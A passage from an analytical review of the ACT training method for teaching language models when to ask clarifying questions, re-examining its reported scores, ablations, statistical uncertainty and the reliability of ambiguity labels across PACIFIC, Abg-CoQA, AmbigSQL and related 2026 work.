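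One simple remedy is to compare models only on conversations in which both asked a clarifying question, although their questions may still draw different replies from the user. Another is to give every model the same clarifying question and reply and score what it says next, much as Chen and colleagues did when they tested Gemini on AmbigSQL. This measures how well a model uses the reply but not how good its own questions are, so the trajectory-level score is still necessary.

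### The smallest useful set of measures

Someone judging a model that chooses between asking and answering can get by with five numbers:

- how often it asks on ambiguous requests;
- how often it asks on clear requests;
- how often the final answer is right on ambiguous requests, with every reading tested as in Abg-CoQA;
- how often the final answer is right on clear requests;
- how often it answers correctly after a fixed clarifying question and reply.

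Accuracy and macro F1 are unnecessary because both can be calculated from the two rates of asking and the share of ambiguous requests. The two rates can also be used to estimate how the model would behave where ambiguity is rarer or more common than in the test, provided the requests are similar. Final answers need separate scores for ambiguous and clear requests because the clear ones dominate any average. On PACIFIC, a 20-point improvement on ambiguous turns would raise the overall trajectory-level score by only about three points.

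The most serious omission would be how often a model asks clarifying questions about clear requests. A simulated user answers every question, however many the model asks, so a model that asked about everything could still get perfect trajectory-level and post-clarification scores.

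## Reported gains on question answering and database queries

Chen and colleagues train Zephyr on 50, 100 and 250 conversations from each corpus. At each size they compare ACT with SFT on the same data and with DPO on distilled pairs, in which the preferred response always comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. One set of pairs uses Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the other uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

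"Learning to Clarify" also tests Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO), a 2024 method for tasks such as arithmetic, on PACIFIC and AmbigSQL. The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and DPO trains it to prefer reasoning that leads to the right result over reasoning that leads to a wrong one. The updated model then writes the replies for the next round. IRPO therefore trains on the model's own samples, as ACT does, but doesn't simulate a user. The IRPO model also has the advantage of writing out its reasoning at test time.

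### PACIFIC

Each cell gives the scores with 50, 100 and 250 conversations:

| Method | Macro F1 | Turn-level F1 | Trajectory-level F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 / 82.3 / 86.9 | 57.8 / 58.6 / 65.1 | 61.3 / 60.3 / 63.3 | 43.5 / 49.9 / 56.7 |
| Distilled pairs (Gemini) | 75.5 / 68.8 / 65.6 | 61.7 / 53.3 / 53.6 | 55.7 / 53.3 / 54.1 | 30.8 / 31.7 / 30.9 |
| Distilled pairs (Claude) | 74.8 / 83.0 / 82.8 | 62.0 / 59.0 / 43.3 | 56.3 / 53.7 / 38.6 | 31.9 / 29.3 / 19.6 |
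| IRPO | 67.7 / 84.5 / 85.4 | 59.1 / 60.4 / 64.9 | 56.7 / 55.2 / 58.4 | 34.4 / 38.2 / 40.3 |
| ACT | 82.2 / 86.0 / 89.6 | 62.8 / 65.0 / 68.1 | 61.9 / 62.0 / 65.7 | 57.2 / 57.4 / 62.0 |

ACT has the best score on every measure at every size. Its lead over SFT is largest with 50 conversations, at 13.2 points of macro F1 and 13.7 points after a clarifying question. With 250 conversations, these leads shrink to 2.7 and 5.3 points.

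The final answers improve much less. ACT raises the trajectory-level score over SFT by only 0.6 points with 50 conversations and 2.4 points with 250. IRPO and both kinds of distilled pairs score lower than SFT on this measure at every training-set size. The Claude pairs do especially badly with 250 conversations, when Zephyr's score falls to 38.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 42.0 when prompted with ten example conversations, so Zephyr may have become more like Claude.

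Chen and colleagues say that ACT is five times as data-efficient as SFT. This is true of the post-clarification score, where ACT with 50 conversations (57.2) slightly beats SFT with 250 (56.7). For macro F1 the factor is about two, because ACT with 50 conversations matches SFT with 100. ACT has no such advantage on final answers, where SFT with 250 conversations beats ACT with 100.

Among the prompted models, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the standard prompt. Its macro F1 (81.4) and trajectory-level score (58.7) were both slightly below those of ACT with 50 conversations. Gemini 1.5 Flash, when prompted to first state whether the request was ambiguous, scored 62.0 at the trajectory level, about the same as ACT. Some of the difference between trained and prompted models may come from answer format. PACIFIC's metric scores a full sentence lower than a bare "$3,419", and training gives a model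 more examples of the corpus's terse style.

### The advertised gain of 35.7%

In their announcement on Google's research blog, Chen and colleagues highlight two results on PACIFIC with 50 conversations. Ambiguity recognition improved by 19.1%, as macro F1 rose from 69.0 to 82.2, and "multi-turn task performance" improved by 35.7%, from 45.6 to 61.9 at the trajectory level.

The two percentages have different baselines. The first compares ACT with SFT on the same model, Zephyr. The second compares Zephyr after ACT with a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro. The announcement states this, but a reader could easily mistake both for gains over SFT on Zephyr. The paper's table gives Gemini's score as 45.7, which would make the gain over Gemini 35.4%. The gain in trajectory-level F1 over SFT on Zephyr is 1.0%.

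The fine-tuned Gemini is a weak baseline. The same model scored 58.7 without fine-tuning, with only ten example conversations in its prompt, and fine-tuning on 50 conversations lowered that score by 13 points. ACT's lead over the model without fine-tuning is 5.5%.

The fine-tuned Gemini seems to have most of its trouble after the clarifying question. With 250 training conversations, it had a macro F1 of 88.0, better than Zephyr after SFT, but its post-clarification score was only 10.2, and that score was similar at the two smaller training sizes. Chen and colleagues also trained the two models differently. They updated all of Zephyr's parameters for up to eight passes through the data, but trained only a small adapter for Gemini, for up to four passes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether ACT is better than SFT.

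### How often the models ask

Combining macro F1 with accuracy makes it possible to work out how often each model asks. Chen and colleagues give the accuracy figures in the 2024 version of their paper, where the macro F1 scores for SFT and ACT on PACIFIC are the same as in the final version. With 320 ambiguous turns among 1,982, the two figures imply roughly these rates:

| | Asks on ambiguous turns | Asks on clear turns |
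|---|---|---|
| SFT, 50 conversations | 34% | 3% |
| ACT, 50 conversations | 57% | 1% |
| SFT, 250 conversations | 75% | 3% |
| ACT, 250 conversations | 75% | 1% |

(The published figures for ACT with 100 conversations don't quite fit together, so the table leaves that size out.)

With 50 training conversations, Zephyr asks a clarifying question on many more of the ambiguous turns after ACT than after SFT, though it still guesses on over 40% of them. With 250, it asks on about three quarters after either method. ACT's remaining advantage in macro F1 comes from asking fewer needless questions, which are already rare after SFT.

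Final answers improve so little partly because ACT rarely asks a question. With 50 conversations, it asks on about 206 of the 1,982 turns, so a gain of 13.7 points on those turns adds at most 1.4 points to the average. When the model answers immediately, the average score works out to about 62.9 for SFT and 62.4 for ACT. Direct answers didn't improve, even though ACT guessed on about 70 fewer ambiguous turns.

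One reason may be that guesses on PACIFIC are often correct. In one example, a user asks for the total liabilities of a company called IMFT, and the table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. The SFT model answered "$909". The ACT model asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and answered correctly. But the most recent year is a sensible default, and the SFT model would have received full marks if the user had meant 2019. ACT gains nothing on the overall score when its question only confirms what the model would have guessed.

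### Abg-CoQA

Chen and colleagues didn't run IRPO on Abg-CoQA, which involves no arithmetic. Scores are again for 50, 100 and 250 conversations:

| Method | Macro F1 | Turn-level similarity | Trajectory-level similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.6 / 52.6 / 53.5 | 53.3 / 63.1 / 64.0 | 64.2 / 69.4 / 66.2 |
| Distilled pairs (Gemini) | 46.9 / 47.8 / 46.0 | 57.2 / 61.9 / 61.9 | 61.2 / 67.1 / 66.3 |
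| Distilled pairs (Claude) | 44.7 / 44.8 / 46.3 | 57.9 / 62.0 / 62.6 | 61.5 / 66.4 / 67.0 |
| ACT | 52.3 / 51.1 / 53.3 | 66.2 / 69.5 / 72.5 | 68.8 / 71.4 / 75.1 |

ACT mainly improves the answers here, whereas on PACIFIC it mainly improved the choice between asking and answering. Its trajectory-level gains over SFT are 4.6, 2.0 and 8.9 points with 50, 100 and 250 conversations. Macro F1 rises only with 50 conversations, and falls below SFT by 1.5 points with 100 and 0.2 points with 250. Chen and colleagues attribute these drops partly to inconsistent ambiguity labels.

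These macro F1 scores are all low, since a model that never asks for clarification gets about 47. With 100 conversations, the accuracy figures in the 2024 version imply that the SFT model asked for clarification on about 38% of ambiguous questions and 25% of clear ones, while the ACT model did so on about 5% and 1%. Even with 250 conversations, ACT seems to ask on only one in ten ambiguous questions.

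Clarifying questions therefore can't account for most of ACT's better answers on this corpus. A model that rarely asks them avoids needless questions about clear passages, which would help its turn-level score, and ACT's success test rewards answers close in meaning to the corpus's own. The results on this corpus are evidence that ACT can improve answers about a passage, but almost no evidence that it teaches a model to ask clarifying questions.

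With ten example conversations in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.2 at the trajectory level, so ACT overtook it only with 250 conversations. Giving Gemini more examples didn't help; it scored 71.1 with 250. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest macro F1 with the standard prompt (66.0), but its final answers scored only 54.3. In the 2024 version of the paper, Gemini Ultra, an older model, scored 77.5, above ACT's best result. The final tables omit this score, although one caption still describes Gemini Ultra's performance as the strongest.

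### AmbigSQL

Half the requests in AmbigSQL are ambiguous, so accuracy is a fair measure of the choice of action:

| Method | Action accuracy | Execution match | Execution match after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.4 / 97.2 / 99.8 | 21.9 / 43.3 / 51.0 | 13.9 / 34.3 / 50.7 |
| Distilled pairs (Gemini) | 77.7 / 98.7 / 97.3 | 42.6 / 45.1 / 49.7 | 31.5 / 45.3 / 44.2 |
| Distilled pairs (Claude) | 78.0 / 99.8 / 99.7 | 40.9 / 47.8 / 50.7 | 41.2 / 44.8 / 50.3 |
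| IRPO | 91.0 / 96.2 / 97.0 | 27.8 / 45.0 / 49.7 | 30.8 / 37.0 / 45.6 |
| ACT | 80.8 / 99.2 / 99.9 | 43.6 / 48.0 / 52.3 | 38.1 / 49.6 / 53.0 |

When trained on 50 conversations, IRPO chooses the right action on 91.0% of requests and ACT on 80.8%. But IRPO's final queries return the right result only 27.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for ACT. Accuracy in choosing actions therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the user gets the right data, at least for a model that hasn't yet learned to write SQL.

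ACT's execution match is about twice that of SFT at this size, one of the largest gains in the paper. However, DPO on the distilled Gemini pairs reaches 42.6, one point less than ACT, and DPO on the distilled Claude pairs beats ACT after a clarifying question. Neither set of pairs was built to contrast asking with answering, so most of the gain over SFT here may come from using DPO on queries written by stronger models rather than from that contrast.

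With 100 conversations, every method chooses the right action at least 96% of the time, which leaves little to learn about when to ask. With 250, SFT trails ACT by 1.3 points in execution match. The test has 2,068 requests, and the choice of requests alone gives each of these two scores a standard error of about 1.1 points, so SFT and ACT are roughly tied.

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on all 14,000 training examples, which raised execution match to 63.1. They didn't run ACT on the full set. They expect SFT to start catching up with ACT when there is plenty of data, and the results with 250 conversations are consistent with that.

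Prompted models wrote better SQL than the trained Zephyr model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's queries returned the right result for 66.5% of requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro's for 63.5%, even though Claude chose correctly between asking and answering only 68.5% of the time and Gemini 72.1%. After a clarifying question, both exceeded 72%, while Zephyr reached 60.4% after training on the whole corpus. A developer who wants correct queries would probably gain more from a stronger model than from better training in when to ask. Chen and colleagues suggest that ACT might also improve larger models, but they didn't test this.

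### What each part of ACT contributes

The ablations use PACIFIC with 50 conversations:

| Training | Macro F1 | Turn-level F1 | Trajectory-level F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT with random actions | 63.2 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| DPO on the fixed ask-versus-answer pairs | 74.8 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| Sampling from the policy, no simulation | 81.4 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
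| Full ACT | 82.2 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

The fixed pairs and sampling produce nearly all of the gain in macro F1. For answers given after a clarifying question, the fixed pairs lower the score by 3.0 points, sampling raises it by 9.6, and simulation raises it by a further 7.1. Sampling therefore contributes at least as much as simulation to using the user's reply, although Chen and colleagues stress simulation.

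The trajectory-level scores are less favorable. Every partial version of ACT produces worse final answers than SFT, and the full method produces slightly better ones. Contrasting two first replies seems to teach the model whether to ask or answer but make its final answers worse, and simulation makes up for that loss. Developers who skip simulation to save money should therefore check the final answers as well as how well the model chooses.

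In the test with random actions, many pairs rewarded the wrong action, so the low score shows only that training on bad pairs does harm. Showing that a contrast between asking and answering helps would require a control in which the preferred responses are sound but the pairs do not systematically contrast the two actions.

The distilled pairs come closer to such a control, and with 50 conversations they match the ask-versus-answer pairs on macro F1 (75.5 and 74.8, against 74.8). The ask-versus-answer pairs score about nine points higher after clarification and about three points higher on final answers. Without sampling, there is therefore no sign on PACIFIC that contrasting the two actions improves the choice between them more than ordinary pairs from strong models do. However, results for the distilled pairs become erratic with more data, and Chen and colleagues report no results for the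 fixed ask-versus-answer pairs at those sizes.

### Why two versions of the paper give different scores for DPO

In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues report a macro F1 of 59.4 for "naive DPO" on PACIFIC with 50 conversations. In the final version, they report 74.8 for DPO without sampling. The two scores come from different experiments, and the 74.8 already appears among the 2024 ablations, so it is not a correction of the 59.4.

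Naive DPO used distilled pairs that always ranked Gemini Ultra 1.0's response above Gemini Pro 1.0's, with no action specified in the prompt. The score of 74.8 comes from ACT's fixed ask-versus-answer pairs. For the final version, Chen and colleagues dropped naive DPO and added distilled pairs from newer models. One of these sets also happens to produce a score of 74.8.

The choice of teacher probably explains the low score. When Gemini Ultra received the same type of prompt in the evaluation, it almost never asked a clarifying question on PACIFIC. So most of its winning replies were answers, even to ambiguous requests, and DPO on those pairs would teach Zephyr to guess.

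With 250 conversations, naive DPO reached a macro F1 of 87.7. All four of its scores were within a point of SFT's, so if training started from the SFT model, DPO may have hardly changed it. Across the three sets of distilled pairs, macro F1 at this size ranges from 65.6 to 87.7. A single distilled baseline is therefore weak evidence of how well ordinary DPO would do, and the size of ACT's lead depends heavily on the choice of teachers.

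### Other base models

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2B and on Mistral 7B, the model from which Zephyr's developers made Zephyr by training it on instructions and preferences. Each cell gives the score after SFT and then after ACT, with 50 PACIFIC conversations:

| Base model | Macro F1 | Trajectory-level F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 57.7 → 62.7 | 40.5 → 44.0 | 17.0 → 24.8 |
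| Mistral 7B | 57.7 → 75.7 | 51.4 → 57.6 | 27.7 → 31.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.0 → 82.2 | 61.3 → 61.9 | 43.5 → 57.2 |

ACT improves all three models. It improves Mistral's and Gemma's final answers more than Zephyr's, so a model with more room to improve may gain more than Zephyr's 0.6 points.

The choice of starting model still matters more than ACT. With SFT alone, replacing Mistral with Zephyr raises the trajectory-level score by 9.9 points, while ACT raises Mistral's by 6.2. Mistral after ACT also scores lower than Zephyr after SFT, both on final answers and after a clarifying question.

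Chen and colleagues conclude that ACT is "model agnostic" from results on three small models, two of them closely related, using one corpus and one training size.

### How certain the differences are

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. With only 50 conversations, the result could depend a good deal on which ones they drew, as well as on randomness in training, sampling and the simulated user. Repeating the experiment with two more draws of 50 conversations would have been the most useful addition to the paper.

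In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 45.1 and a trajectory-level similarity of 59.8 for SFT on Abg-CoQA with 250 conversations. In the final version, these scores are 53.5 and 66.2. ACT's scores didn't change, so its macro F1 went from 8.2 points above SFT's to 0.2 points below. Chen and colleagues don't explain the revision. It may reflect better tuning of SFT rather than chance, but either way a difference of a few points on this corpus could easily disappear.

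The post-clarification scores are also uncertain because they rest on few conversations. By the estimates above, the PACIFIC scores with 50 training conversations come from about 165 conversations for SFT and 205 for ACT. The difference of 13.7 points therefore has a standard error of up to about 5, excluding variation between training runs. With 250 training conversations, the difference is 5.3 points and its standard error is up to about 4. The larger gain is probably real, but the smaller one could be due to chance. Neither calculation accounts for the two models having asked about different requests.

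### Later comparisons

Two papers from 2026 include ACT as a baseline. Neither reproduces the original experiment.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train an agent by comparing the outcomes of asking a question and continuing without it. They adapted ACT to Qwen3-4B and ran it with three random seeds on IN3 and AskBench, two benchmarks of requests with missing information or false premises. ACT scored lower than their method on both. However, they trained ACT on a fixed set of pairs, without the sampling and simulation used in full ACT. On PACIFIC, those two steps provided more than half of ACT's gain in macro F1 and all of its gain after a clarifying question.

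In the same paper, scores varied between seeds even when Huang and colleagues hadn't trained the model. The five prompting methods had standard deviations between 1.4 and 4.2 points on IN3.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* lists ACT's published scores on PACIFIC next to those of its own reinforcement learning method. It says it did not rerun ACT for the main table because the training code isn't fully available. It reports comparisons on the same base model in an appendix.

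In the main table, the new method reaches an F1 of 79.5 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, against 68.1 for ACT. The 79.5 measures final answers, but the 68.1 is ACT's turn-level score. ACT's comparable trajectory-level score is 65.7, so the real gap is larger than the gap in the table. It's also hard to interpret, because the Qwen model is newer than ACT's Zephyr model and had about 15,000 PACIFIC training examples, while ACT had 1,923. The paper describes its external comparisons as context rather than a direct contest.

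The Qwen model asks a clarifying question on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, compared with an estimated 75% and 1% for ACT with 250 conversations. The Qwen model gives better final answers, but it would ask users many more unnecessary questions.

A limited search found no independent replication of the full ACT method and no test of it on a current frontier model. The strongest models in Chen and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Their finding that a tuned 7-billion-parameter model can match prompted frontier models applies to models of that generation, and mainly on PACIFIC.

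## Where ambiguity labels come from and how far results depend on them

ACT relies on ambiguity labels at three points. They determine which action the rejected reply in each fixed pair should take, whether a reply sampled from the policy counts as a mistake, and how the trained model scores on macro F1. If the labels contain a consistent mistake, a model that learns the mistake gets a higher score. Developers can get labels from five sources:

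| Source | What decides the label | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogue turns | Whether the person playing the assistant asked | Reflects how people handle real requests | People differ on when to ask |
| Requests made vague on purpose | Whether someone removed a detail | Cheap, and the missing detail is known | The edit may leave traces in the wording |
| A language model's judgment | The verdict of a model that reads the request | Needs no annotators | Most models see too much ambiguity |
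| Disagreement among sampled answers | Whether the answers differ in meaning | Can reflect what the model knows | Models also disagree when they don't know the answer |
| Simulated outcomes | Whether asking leads to more right answers | Measures whether a question helps | Needs known answers and a realistic simulated user |

Real corpora often mix these sources. In PACIFIC, for instance, people wrote the dialogues but made some requests vague on purpose.

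### What the agreement figures measure

Chen and colleagues assume that the people in their corpora asked questions at the right moments. They consider this reasonable for PACIFIC, where annotator agreement is 0.62, and less so for Abg-CoQA, where it is 0.26, although the two figures measure different things.

The figure for Abg-CoQA is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

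$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Guo and colleagues calculated kappa from 68 questions, each of which two crowdworkers marked as ambiguous or clear.

If each worker marked 11.5% of the questions as ambiguous, the rate in the whole corpus, they would have agreed on about 85% of the questions, compared with 80% by chance. Only about a third of the questions that one worker marked as ambiguous would also have been marked by the other. Because the sample is small, the standard error of kappa is about 0.2 under the same assumption, so the true value could be close to zero or above 0.6.

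PACIFIC's 0.62 is weak evidence that two people would agree on when to ask a clarifying question. It comes from two verifiers who checked each turn of the finished conversations for mistakes, such as incoherence, and sent faulty turns back to the annotator. The assistant had already asked or answered in these conversations, so checking them was a different task from deciding whether a request needs a question. The verifiers' first round found 212 mistakes in 19,008 turns (1.1%). Deng and colleagues don't name the statistic behind the 0.62.

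### Whether disagreement explains the scores on Abg-CoQA

Trained models choose badly between asking and answering on Abg-CoQA, and Chen and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels may be the reason. One way to test this is to work out how well a second human annotator would score against the first one's labels. If both call the same share $p$ of questions ambiguous, the second annotator's scores are

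$$F_1^{\text{ask}} = 1 - (1-\kappa)(1-p), \qquad F_1^{\text{answer}} = 1 - (1-\kappa)p,$$

and their mean is

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}.$$

The share $p$ cancels, so with a kappa of 0.26, a second person would get a macro F1 of about 63. Because of this disagreement, a model can't get a high score unless it learns the habits of these particular annotators.

But the trained models scored well below 63. Zephyr's best score was 53.5 after SFT and 53.3 after ACT, and a model that never asks gets about 47. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 with ten example conversations in its prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 61.2 when they reasoned in writing first. These prompted models did about as well as a second annotator would against the same inconsistent labels. Annotator disagreement can explain why no model scored 80 or 90, but not why Zephyr trailed the prompted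 models by about ten points. Noise in a small training set and the shortage of ambiguous examples may each account for some of that difference. The standard error of kappa makes the figure of 63 uncertain by about ten points.

If PACIFIC's 0.62 were a kappa for ambiguity labels, the same formula would give a second person a score of 81. Yet with 250 training conversations, SFT reached 86.9 and ACT 89.6. Either the models learned the annotators' habits better than another person would, or the 0.62 measures something else. The second explanation is more likely, given the description of the verifiers' task.

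Abg-CoQA's labels have other weaknesses that kappa doesn't measure. For 11% of the ambiguous questions, the annotator wrote only one reply to the clarifying question. Guo and colleagues explain that in most of these cases the annotator was confirming a guess that was very likely to be right. The label still treats a clarifying question as the correct response, although an immediate answer would satisfy nearly every user. The annotators also saw only the last turn or two of each conversation, so a question they labeled ambiguous might have been clear to someone who had read the whole conversation.

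Chen and colleagues give more weight to the final answers on this corpus because its labels are inconsistent. This helps, but the evaluation still depends on the labels. The annotator who labeled a question ambiguous also wrote its possible interpretations and their answers, and the trajectory-level score uses these as the users' goals.

### What the pseudo-label experiment shows

Human labels cost money, so Chen and colleagues tested whether ACT can do without them. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the conversations in PACIFIC and had it label each of the assistant's replies as a clarifying question or an answer. It had no examples to work from, yet its labels matched the human ones on 98.5% of the replies. Zephyr then trained with ACT on these "pseudo-labels":

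| Conversations | Labels | Macro F1 | Trajectory-level F1 | Post-clarification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Human | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| 50 | Gemini | 80.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| 100 | Human | 86.0 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| 100 | Gemini | 84.8 | 61.5 | 56.1 |
| 250 | Human | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 |
| 250 | Gemini | 89.0 | 64.9 | 61.0 |

The pseudo-labels lowered macro F1 by 2.1 points with 50 conversations and by 0.6 with 250. Chen and colleagues see almost no difference in performance and conclude that ACT could work well on small amounts of unlabeled conversation "in the wild". The differences are small, but with 50 conversations they eliminate ACT's slim advantage over SFT in final answers, where SFT scored 61.3 at the trajectory level.

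The conclusion about unlabeled conversations goes beyond what the experiment shows, because Gemini was given the human reply before it assigned the label. When the assistant in the corpus replies, "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?", Gemini only has to recognize that this is a question. The person who wrote it had already noticed that the table has one row for leases and another for loans. The 98.5% therefore shows that Gemini can tell a question from an answer, but not that it can tell whether a request is ambiguous.

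Chen and colleagues' other results show how much harder the second task is. When the same model was given ten example conversations and had to decide for itself whether to ask or answer, its macro F1 was 81.4 on PACIFIC and 55.5 on Abg-CoQA.

The difference matters most for the conversations a company is likely to have. Suppose its logs come from an assistant that guesses whenever a request is ambiguous. Even if Gemini correctly labeled every reply as an answer, the answer would be the preferred response in every pair, and ACT would train the new model to guess too. These pseudo-labels are useful only if whoever wrote the original replies knew when to ask. Chen and colleagues mention that some data may need an extra step, such as inferring from the conversation whether the user was satisfied, but they don't test one.

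The experiment is also a mild test of ACT, because a wrong action label doesn't necessarily reverse a pair. If Gemini mislabels the question about recorded investments as an answer, Algorithm 1 still keeps that question as the preferred reply. The rejected reply will be another question, so the pair provides no information about when to ask. The wrong label does harm in the second phase, where a question from the policy counts as the wrong action and a guess counts as the right one. The guess becomes the preferred reply if it happens to match the user's goal. Perhaps six of the roughly 385 replies in fifty conversations would have a wrong label.

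### Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous

A developer without suitable replies could show a model only the request and its context, and have it label the request as ambiguous or unambiguous. In May 2026, Su and Cardie tested ten older-generation models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, on this task. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 labeled ambiguous and 425 unambiguous.

Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but did noticeably worse on the unambiguous ones, many of which they called ambiguous. GPT-4, by contrast, was right on about 90% of the unambiguous questions but recognized only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Two developers who followed the same procedure with different models could therefore end up with very different training sets.

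Labeling too many requests as ambiguous does the most harm where ambiguity is rare. Suppose a model flags 70% of ambiguous requests and 50% of clear ones (invented figures), and 13% of requests are ambiguous, as in PACIFIC. Out of 1,000 requests, it would correctly flag 91 and wrongly flag 435, so only about one in six flagged requests would need a clarifying question.

The models' behavior was quite different from their judgments. When Su and Cardie gave them only the questions, more than 95% of the replies typically contained an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. A developer who labeled questions by a model's behavior would conclude that almost none need clarification, while one who used its explicit judgments would usually conclude that most do.

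When relevant Wikipedia passages were added to the prompt, the models recognized more of the unambiguous questions, but their accuracy on the ambiguous ones stayed about the same or fell. Su and Cardie suspect that the models take the passages as a sign that the question can be answered, without checking whether the passages support several readings. That would be a serious problem for labeling a corpus such as PACIFIC, where every request comes with a table and text.

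Su and Cardie also compared each model's reasons with people's for the ambiguous questions that the model had recognized. The models too often attributed the ambiguity to people or things that share a name, and too rarely to scope. The scope is unclear in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", for example, because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A model may therefore assign the right label for the wrong reason, and a clarifying question based on that reason could miss what the user left out.

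### Requests made vague on purpose

Labeling a request ambiguous because a detail was removed from it can still require judgment, since a missing detail doesn't always leave the reader in doubt. In the conversation from PACIFIC about recorded investments, the user also asks, "What were the write-offs in December 2019?" The annotator had removed "lease and loan receivables", so the request is labeled as needing a clarifying question, and the assistant asks which portfolio segment the user means. The user wants both. The text next to the table gives both figures in one sentence, $16 million for leases and $47 million for loans, so the assistant could have satisfied the user at once by repeating them.

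AmbigSQL has similar cases. The request about which "ones" live in Indiana, an example that Chen and colleagues gave Gemini to imitate, also covers those who have "done treatment on more than 2 treatments", so a reader could probably tell that "ones" means the professionals. The request for singers "ordered by age" doesn't specify a direction, but SQL sorts from lowest to highest by default, and many users would accept that.

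The scores on AmbigSQL also look suspiciously high. After SFT on 250 conversations, Zephyr chose the right action on 99.8% of requests, about 30 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zephyr probably learned which kinds of requests are labeled vague or clear in this corpus. It seems unlikely that a 7-billion-parameter model became so much better than the other two at understanding what database users mean.

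Some of what it learned may be legitimate, such as a rule that a request to sort must include a direction. Some may be traces of the rewriting. Gemini wrote only the vague requests, so any habit of its wording gives the label away. The vague version also tends to be shorter, because it is the clear version with something missing. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether models use such traces, but several experiments could:

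- Train a classifier on the requests without the database schemas. If it is still nearly perfect, then choosing the right action on AmbigSQL doesn't require comparing the request with the database.
- Have Gemini paraphrase the clear requests as well, so that both halves have the same writer, and see how far the trained model's accuracy falls.
- Test the trained model on requests that real users left vague by accident. CoSQL contains some ambiguous requests, which people could relabel while ignoring its poor clarifying questions.

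The 99.8% is evidence that Zephyr learned AmbigSQL's rules, but such tests are still needed to show whether it would ask real database users for clarification at the right times.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

If a request is ambiguous, a model that answers it several times may give several different answers. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, turn this idea into a way of labeling requests, but they sample from five different models instead of sampling one model repeatedly. Each model answers the request once, and an embedding model groups answers with the same meaning. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the uncertainty is the entropy

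$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If all five models give the same answer, the entropy is zero. If four answers match and one differs, the entropy is $-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 \approx 0.50$. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for asking at 0.45, so one differing answer is enough to exceed it.

This signal mixes ambiguity with ignorance. Five models might all answer a question as being about Queen Anne but give different dates for her accession, and asking "Which queen do you mean?" wouldn't help. They might also all answer "6 February 1952" to a question about "the queen" because Elizabeth II is the obvious guess, even though the question has at least three interpretations.

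Yang and colleagues recognize both problems and add a second signal, a language model's judgment of whether the request is missing essential information. The two signals conflicted on 52% of the roughly 10,000 training requests. Two independent signals would conflict half the time if either of them called for a question on half the requests, so these two seem to have agreed about as often as chance would predict. Another model resolved the conflicts and so determined more than half of the labels, which means CLAIM depends on a language model's judgment much more than its emphasis on uncertainty suggests.

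They trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels from each signal alone and from the full procedure, using SFT, and tested it on three benchmarks. The most informative is CLAMBER, a collection of open-domain requests of which half need clarification, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on CLAMBER |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% |
| Entropy only | 48.6% |
| Language model's judgment only | 51.4% |
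| Both, with conflicts resolved | 62.0% |

Training on either signal alone made the model slightly worse on this benchmark, but combining them helped. A further stage of reinforcement learning raised the score to 65.2%, above the 59.6% that Yang and colleagues got by running the labeling procedure directly on the benchmark. A model can do better than the labels it learns from if some of the labeling mistakes are random and average out.

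On the IN3 benchmark, 88.0% of requests need clarification, so a model that always asked would be slightly more accurate than CLAIM, which reached 87.0%. Llama trained on IN3's labels reached 89.8% on IN3 but only 56.0% on CLAMBER, so what a model learns from one set of labels may not carry over to another.

Yang and colleagues also compared disagreement among the five models with disagreement among repeated samples from a single model. The table shows the share of requests that each method marks as needing a question:

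| Benchmark | Benchmark's own labels | One model, several samples | Five models, one sample each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 53.9% | 77.8% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 34.3% | 73.2% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 31.0% | 61.1% |

A single model tends to repeat the same interpretation, so it misses a lot of ambiguity, especially on IN3. Five models find more, but they mark too many requests as ambiguous on two of the benchmarks. The share of requests marked ambiguous doesn't show whether either method marks the right ones.

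CLAIM needs no human labels, but it makes up to 25 language model calls for a request that turns out to need a clarifying question, including the calls that write and compare possible questions. It uses about 5.7 million tokens for 1,000 training examples.

### Human and model answer sets

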